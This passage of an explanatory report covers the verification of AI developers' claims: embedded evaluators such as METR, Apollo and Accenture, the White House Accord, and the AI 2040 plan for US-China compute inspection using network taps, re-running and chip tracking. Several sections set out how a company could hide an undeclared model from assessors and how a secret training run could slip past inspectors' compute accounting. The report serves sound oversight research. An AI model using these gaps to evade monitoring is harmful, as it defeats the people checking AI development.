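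This access would be useful for checking launch status, since an evaluator who follows deployment decisions should learn when staff start using a model. Accenture's independence is the weak point. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes. The open letter, published the same day as the partnership announcement, rules out evaluators that have other significant business with the developer, which appears to exclude Accenture. Accenture has a strong reason to keep a valuable partner happy, even if nobody at Anthropic asks it to soften a finding.

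Anthropic seems to recognise part of the problem. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, it said it was funding Accenture because the work was urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. The partnership is not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Anthropic promised further evaluators within weeks.

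METR came next, under the mid-October agreement. Critics question its independence too. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, points to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, while METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Personal ties are a concern in a field this small, but they threaten independence less than a large contract that the developer can cancel.

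In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also proposed a law on the most advanced AI, with embedded evaluators as one of its five elements. A law could fix the terms of access, so that a company could not narrow them in negotiations with each evaluator.

By early December, the other companies had expressed general support but made no comparable public agreements. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had welcomed embedded evaluators in September but warned that a handful of organisations should not control oversight. That concern is reasonable because METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it overlooks some kind of evidence at one company, it may well overlook it at the other.

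### The White House Accord

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump unveiled in late September. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions and values. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies also pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

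The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. A company that never appointed an auditor would face bad publicity, and perhaps a complaint that it had misled its customers, but no penalty under the accord. A company could arguably satisfy the auditor clause by having one outside organisation review its safety policies for two weeks, without entering the building or seeing an unreleased model. An audit at the lowest of the four assurance levels could therefore meet the company's promise.

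OpenAI wrote that its four agreements support its commitments under the accord, which is plausible because the agreements go well beyond what the clause requires. For Google, Meta and Nvidia, the accord creates a new public expectation. NPR found that outside evaluators still have less power than the companies, since no common rules set how much access a company must give.

### Could an assessor find an undeclared model?

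The published terms do not give the four assessors a complete list of OpenAI's internal models, records of how the company divides its computing power, or the right to search for systems outside the agreed scope. If OpenAI's staff were using a model that the company had not mentioned to any of them, the assessors would probably find it only by accident.

Apollo has the best chance of finding an undeclared model by accident. Its third claim concerns internal use, and its access includes monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. If those records covered all of OpenAI's agents, an entry from an unfamiliar model might stand out. But UA.News reports that OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed models and periods, so OpenAI could filter out the entry before Apollo saw the data. Apollo might then report only that it had examined the models it was given. METR will study what OpenAI describes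 as its largest reinforcement learning run. METR would need computing records from outside that run to confirm that it is the largest, and an undeclared model could have come from a smaller run.

Discovery is even less likely if the company chooses whom the assessor interviews. If 200 of a company's 1,000 technical staff used the undeclared model, an assessor who interviewed 20 of the staff at random would have about a 99% chance of meeting at least one user. If only five used it, the chance would be about 10%. But a company that picks the 20 can leave out everyone who knows about the model. Access to Slack would help even more than random interviews, because engineers discuss their tools there every day and mention codenames.

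An assessor has a better chance of noticing that OpenAI has understated what a declared model can do. METR may design its own experiments to draw out a model's behaviour, and it will see records of the model's training and tests. If OpenAI had published a low score after a half-hearted test, those records might show the model doing much harder work. But METR's task is to look for misaligned behaviour, so it may not measure capability systematically. Transluce might also notice an understatement while reviewing OpenAI's tests, but it could not tell the public if OpenAI used the model only internally.

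Anthropic's arrangements look stronger on paper than OpenAI's for verifying both what its systems can do and whether they have been launched, because its evaluators are supposed to follow deployment decisions and speak to staff directly. How well the arrangements work will depend on whether METR and Accenture can use that access without asking permission each time. An evaluator could test this early by asking for the serving logs from a week it chooses and comparing them with the company's list of models.

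OpenAI could close much of the gap without giving Apollo access to its Slack. It could give Apollo a list of every model that staff had used for real work since the summer, with the date each was first used, and attest that the list was complete. Apollo could then choose ten employees at random and ask each which models they had used that week.

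## Verification between rival governments: the AI 2040 transparency plan

METR and Apollo Research can work inside American AI companies only because the companies let them in. A government cannot count on similar access to a rival country's best system, and it has reason to doubt whatever the rival declares about it. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the most detailed proposal for this situation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. It describes year by year how the United States and China could limit AI development together, which in the scenario delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. Plan A is a recommendation that neither government has agreed to, whereas the group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast.

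### Who would see what

The AI 2040 plan favours "total research transparency", as a METR researcher did for companies. Companies would still own and run their data centres, but all training and experiments would take place on shared research campuses. American and Chinese auditors would use their own monitoring devices to make sure that every company's machines there logged what they did. A second kind of data centre would be used only to serve approved models to users.

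| Information | Who would see it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, code and documentation | Anyone | Almost at once |
| Experiments and training runs | Anyone; people who buy computing time on a campus could also run their own tests on unfinished checkpoints | While the run is under way |
| How each data centre uses its chips | Auditors and monitoring devices of both governments | Continuously |
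| Model weights, some training data and settings | Nobody directly | Never |
| Use of AI in dangerous fields, such as research relevant to pandemics | Safety researchers, through logs carried to the campuses under guard | After a delay |
| Most everyday use by customers | Private, with the fullest privacy only for models behind the frontier | Never |

The deployment lag would almost disappear, because outsiders could test a model before its training had finished. To keep the weights from leaking, the plan would limit the data leaving a campus to about one megabyte a second, auction that capacity, and publish a copy online of everything sent out. At that speed, a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter could still get out in about 12 days, so the limit protects the weights only if somebody also examines what is leaving.

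AI 2040 also considers two options less open than total transparency. Under "filtered transparency", researchers and auditors would work inside a secure boundary and outsiders would get redacted reports. Under "algorithmic security", the people inside could not leave, and they could send out only finished models. The authors guess that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under total transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. They call these numbers very rough and say they are not security experts. They accept the extra leakage under total transparency because they worry more about poor regulation than about secret projects, and they think regulators would make fewer mistakes if independent scientists could examine the same evidence.

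They also admit that full publicity could discourage companies from looking for bad results, as it could with public reports on internal models.

A ban on large-scale AI research would need much less transparency, because inspectors would only have to confirm that nobody was doing it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is closer to such a ban. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs, track chips and prohibit dangerous research, while letting people keep using today's AI.

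### The monitored sites and the 98.5% figure

Under Plan A, almost all AI chips would end up in licensed data centres that the other government's auditors could inspect. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, calls these data centres "whitesites" in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips.

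New chips are the easy part, because very few companies can make them. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. The two governments would order chip companies to supply only licensed customers, and would put auditors in the factories.

The estimate for existing chips combines two methods. Most of these chips are in giant data centres, which are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power station produces. Inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, give a similar figure, saying that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare.

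Nobody has tried this, and the customer records are the weakest part because smugglers keep the real buyers' names out of them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is roughly 3% of the world's total, twice the share expected to go undetected under the plan. Many of these chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres that inspectors could find in other ways. But even if the records led to every other chip in the world, inspectors would still have to find about half of the smuggled ones to reach 98.5%.

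The remaining 1.5% is also a lot of computing power. In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, so 1.5% is about 3 million. Working together for 90 days at 40% of their full speed, they could perform about 9 × 10^27 operations, about 90 times the threshold in the American state laws.

### Checking a declaration without trusting the developer

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. They assumed that algorithms would improve quickly, that developers could spread training across many small sites, and that armies and intelligence agencies would use some of the machines. Most later designs follow roughly the same sequence. To illustrate it, suppose inspectors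 from a rival country visit a data centre belonging to Northfield, the invented developer.

The inspectors first count the chips and compare their serial numbers with delivery records from the factories. If the factories delivered 100,000 chips and the racks hold 95,000, Northfield has to explain where the other 5,000 went.

Devices called network taps then record the traffic on the data centre's cables. The traffic contains trade secrets and customers' data, so Northfield keeps the recording and the inspectors receive only a signed hash of each piece, as *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes. The hash reveals nothing useful about the content but would let the inspectors detect any later change to the recording.

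Later, the inspectors pick some pieces at random, and Northfield has to produce the originals. In the design from *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a computer with no network connection then runs Northfield's declared program again on the recorded input and compares the result with the recorded output. The inspectors learn only whether the two match, in a form both sides agreed on beforehand.

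As with random checks of a company's computing jobs, a small sample can expose a large deception but will probably miss a tiny one. If the inspectors re-run 1% of the pieces and Northfield has falsified 1,000 of them, they are almost certain to catch at least one. A secret training run would need very many false records, so it is much easier to catch than a single secret conversation with a model.

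Re-running the declared work would not reveal whether Northfield's chips had finished it early and used the remaining time for secret work, keeping the results in memory. The inspectors would therefore also measure how long the declared work takes and look for unexplained time. They could wipe the machines' memory at intervals so that secret results could not build up. Power meters offer a cruder check, because a chip waiting for data still draws a good deal of power and one reading can fit several kinds of work.

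### Telling training from serving

Inspectors need to distinguish training a model from serving it (running it to answer requests), because serving is the sign of launch. The two produce different patterns of network traffic. During training, racks of chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights, and each exchange can amount to a terabyte for a trillion-parameter model. During serving, the weights stay fixed, and a rack mainly receives requests and returns text.

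Governments could use this difference to make training impractical in data centres meant for serving. If each rack were limited to 10 megabytes a second, which is probably enough for text, sending one full set of corrections would take about 28 hours. Ordinary training needs a new set every few seconds. However, some training methods compress the corrections and send them rarely. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, was trained this way, and a rough calculation from its settings suggests that such a limit might slow a much larger run only about tenfold. Nobody knows how well these methods work with thousands of racks. Video is another difficulty, because a video service has to send out far more data than a chatbot does.

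A model that is serving requests hasn't always been launched, since testers send it requests too. An inspector would still need the company's own usage records to tell tests from real work.

Plan A would make this easier by separating serving centres from research campuses. To sell its model N7, Northfield would have to get it onto the list of models approved for the serving centres, so N7 could not go on general release before the approval date. If N7 helped Northfield's staff with AI research, it would have to run on a research campus, where both governments' auditors could see the logs. Logs showing N7 writing code for the next model would disprove a claim that it was "not in use".

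Some engineers are working on a more direct proof. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), verification tools could eventually prove that a particular set of chips is running a specific model that has passed agreed tests. Amodo gives a company's internal AI research as an example of where this would apply.

### Accounting for 90 days of computing

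Suppose the inspectors have confirmed that Northfield's data centre holds 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of this speed on average. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the total is

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

The inspectors compare this with what Northfield declared:

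| Work | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | 1.60 × 10^26 |
| Serving N7 to customers | 1.00 × 10^26 |
| Experiments and tests | 0.35 × 10^26 |
| Total declared | 2.95 × 10^26 |
| Available at 40% utilisation | 3.11 × 10^26 |
| Unexplained | 0.16 × 10^26 |

The unexplained 5% of the total comes to about 1.6 × 10^25 operations. That is enough for a substantial undeclared training run, and the resulting model would exceed the European Union's 10^25 threshold for heavier duties.

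The gap may also have an innocent explanation. If the chips had achieved 38% of their full speed, there would be no unexplained work. An error of two percentage points in the utilisation figure can make it look as if there was a secret training run, or conceal a real one. The inspectors should not accept Northfield's own figure. They could estimate utilisation by re-running samples of each kind of declared work on the same type of chip and timing them. If they could measure it only to within two points, they could not rule out a run of this size in a data centre this large.

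### Why computing power limits capability without measuring it

Inspectors can use a record of computing power to estimate how large a training run could have been, but not how good the resulting model is. Two companies that each use 10^26 operations can produce very different models because one has better data or methods. The same number of operations also achieves more as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, Northfield's unexplained 1.6 × 10^25 operations would do as much two years later as 1.4 × 10^26 would do today. An agreement that limited only the number of operations would therefore need to lower the limit regularly. Somebody still has to test a model to find out what it can do, and Plan A would let any member of the public do this on a research campus.

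This is also the main difficulty with hidden sites. The AI 2040 plan argues that a secret project would fall far behind for lack of chips. In one version of the scenario, it has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, or one for every 400 in the world. A run that would keep all the world's chips busy for 90 days would take the secret project about 99 years. If better algorithms reduced the work tenfold, it would take about 10 years, and if they reduced it a hundredfold, about one year. Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The simplified arithmetic above suggests that the time needed depends heavily on how much algorithms improve and how much of the improvement leaks.

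Total research transparency makes that problem worse, since a secret project could read the published algorithms. The plan's main remedy is to prevent the discovery of dangerous algorithms. Progress would come mostly from adding monitored chips, which a secret project cannot copy, and regulators would steer companies away from new methods that are easy to pass on.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the plan was much too weak and wanted legal restrictions on sharing AI research, with Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Kokotajlo argued that such restrictions would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter pointed out that if both governments learned of an extremely efficient algorithm through such inspections, each could run it secretly. Chip counting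 would then offer little protection under either approach.

### How inspectors found a gap in North Korea's declaration

Nuclear inspectors have also had to test whether a declaration is complete. In May 1992 North Korea gave inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) its first list of nuclear material. The list included about 90 grams of plutonium, which North Korea said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

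Checking the 90 grams could show only whether that part of the declaration was correct. To find out whether the declaration left anything out, inspectors took samples from the plant and its waste. Once plutonium is separated from used fuel, a radioactive by-product called americium-241 builds up in it at a known rate, so a sample shows roughly when the separation happened. The samples indicated several separations in different years, and the waste did not match the declared plutonium. North Korea had therefore probably separated more than it had listed.

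The United States also supplied satellite pictures of two sites that looked like undeclared waste stores. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to visit them. North Korea refused, calling them military sites, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had shown that the declaration was almost certainly incomplete, but they could not establish how much plutonium was missing.

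The physical traces of North Korea's work lasted for years, but a chip keeps no comparable trace of its past calculations. Inspectors who arrive later can't reconstruct those calculations unless somebody recorded them at the time, so an agreement on AI would need taps and signed records in place before the period it covers. The North Korean case also shows that evidence from outside the declared sites can matter as much as good measurements inside them, and that finding a gap doesn't force a government to explain it.

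### What engineers have built and tested

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support work on tools for pacing AI development. Amodo is building a pilot system that combines network taps with re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, operates a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its results, including failures. Lucid's test provides more useful evidence because an independent team controls the test plan, though both descriptions come from the builders. Amodo's rack is also more than a thousand times smaller than Northfield's data centre.

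The parts of the plan are at different stages of development. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, April 2026) estimates that taps on the cables between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. Taps on the much busier cables inside it would probably have to be phased in. Re-running a model's work exactly requires software that gives the same answer every time. This looks practical, as the AI developer Thinking Machines reports a slowdown of about 5%.

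Wiping memory is much less advanced. In a first test, Amodo Design took about 24 hours to wipe one rack in a way it could prove to an outsider, and more than 100 terabytes apparently remained unwiped. Leaving storage drives out of the racks might cut the time to less than an hour. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use mathematics to show that someone ran a program correctly without revealing its contents, would remove the need to hand over any recordings. In small trials, producing such a proof took over a million times as long as the original calculation. That slowdown might be tolerable if inspectors asked for very few proofs, but specialists expect it to be considerably greater for long conversations.

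*If you can't trust, then verify*, an introduction to these methods, acknowledges that many parts of them still need extensive work. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware for Plan A would cost a few billion dollars, plus 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. This is small compared with what companies spend on AI, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

### Inspection as a way of spying

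Governments have good reason to fear that inspectors would steal secrets. A state that opens itself to inspection to prove it is complying may become less secure, which Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. They consider it the central political challenge for some agreements. An inspection strict enough to meet AAL-4, which assumes the developer may be trying hard to cheat, would be especially intrusive.

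The technical designs protect secrets by limiting what can leave the isolated computer. This works better for model weights than for ideas. If a rival's machine secretly leaked one kilobit a second, a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years to get out, but a 20-kilobyte description of a new training method would take less than three minutes. Plan A avoids part of this problem by publishing most algorithms, which leaves fewer secrets for inspectors to steal. Plan A predicts that leading companies and much of the US executive branch would dislike publication, because competitors and China would gain the same knowledge.

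Military work is harder to open to inspection. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors could visit without seeing anything else. They also describe a neutral data centre, checked by both sides, where the records could be compared. Location matters, as North Korea's refusal shows, because a government with an undeclared data centre on a military base could give the same reason for keeping inspectors out as one protecting an ordinary military secret.

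Some readers also objected that tracking every AI chip would create a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects this claim. The plan would leave most everyday use private, but customers would have to trust both governments to keep it private.

### Who judges ambiguous evidence

Even with good instruments, someone has to decide what an unexplained 5% means. Northfield might blame a failed experiment, and the inspectors might not believe it. Deciding whether a program is training a model raises a similar problem. No method can classify every possible program correctly, so the parties would have to restrict which kinds of program run on the machines or accept some false alarms. In the race models, where each side's restraint depends on what it sees the other doing, a false alarm could end the agreement.

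AI 2040 argues that publishing the logs would make cheating harder to hide, because a government could outwit a few overworked auditors more easily than everyone who might analyse the records. Publication would help less with an honest disagreement, since analysts could produce thousands of theories about the same 5%, and politicians in each country could choose the one they preferred. The two governments should therefore agree in advance how large a gap triggers a further inspection, how quickly it takes place, and what follows if one side refuses. With Northfield's figures, they might inspect any gap above 10^25 operations, but treat no gap as proof of cheating until the inspection was over.

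### Whether the governments would agree

Many critics doubt that the two governments would sign. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan relies on an American president being able to quickly compel private laboratories, reorganise their data centres and commit the country for a decade. But Congress controls legislation and spending, and companies could go to court to defend their property. Friedman also thinks the plan does not account for how AI could concentrate power within China's party-state.

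Alexander argues that China would have reasons to accept. Its leaders share many of the same fears about AI, and because China is behind, an enforced tie would suit it. This depends on China staying behind and knowing it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that pursuing the plan would fail to achieve its authors' goals. In discussion of that essay, the authors conceded that their argument would be significantly weaker if China caught up, or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. They added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. That is true, but both governments must want an agreement at the same time, and that period could be short.

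An agreement could also collapse after it began. Alexander notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades before Russia and the United States let them lapse, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years. Plan A accepts this risk, which is one reason it proposes to keep developing AI under supervision instead of stopping for as long as possible.

Friedman's objection is strongest against the plan as a whole, since a government could adopt parts of it without a treaty. The United States could require taps in its own largest data centres, both to check American companies' declarations and to find out whether the equipment works. Alexander, who has recommended grants to organisations developing this technology, estimates that it would take one or two years to get ready, so a government that waited for a crisis before funding it would have to negotiate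 without it.
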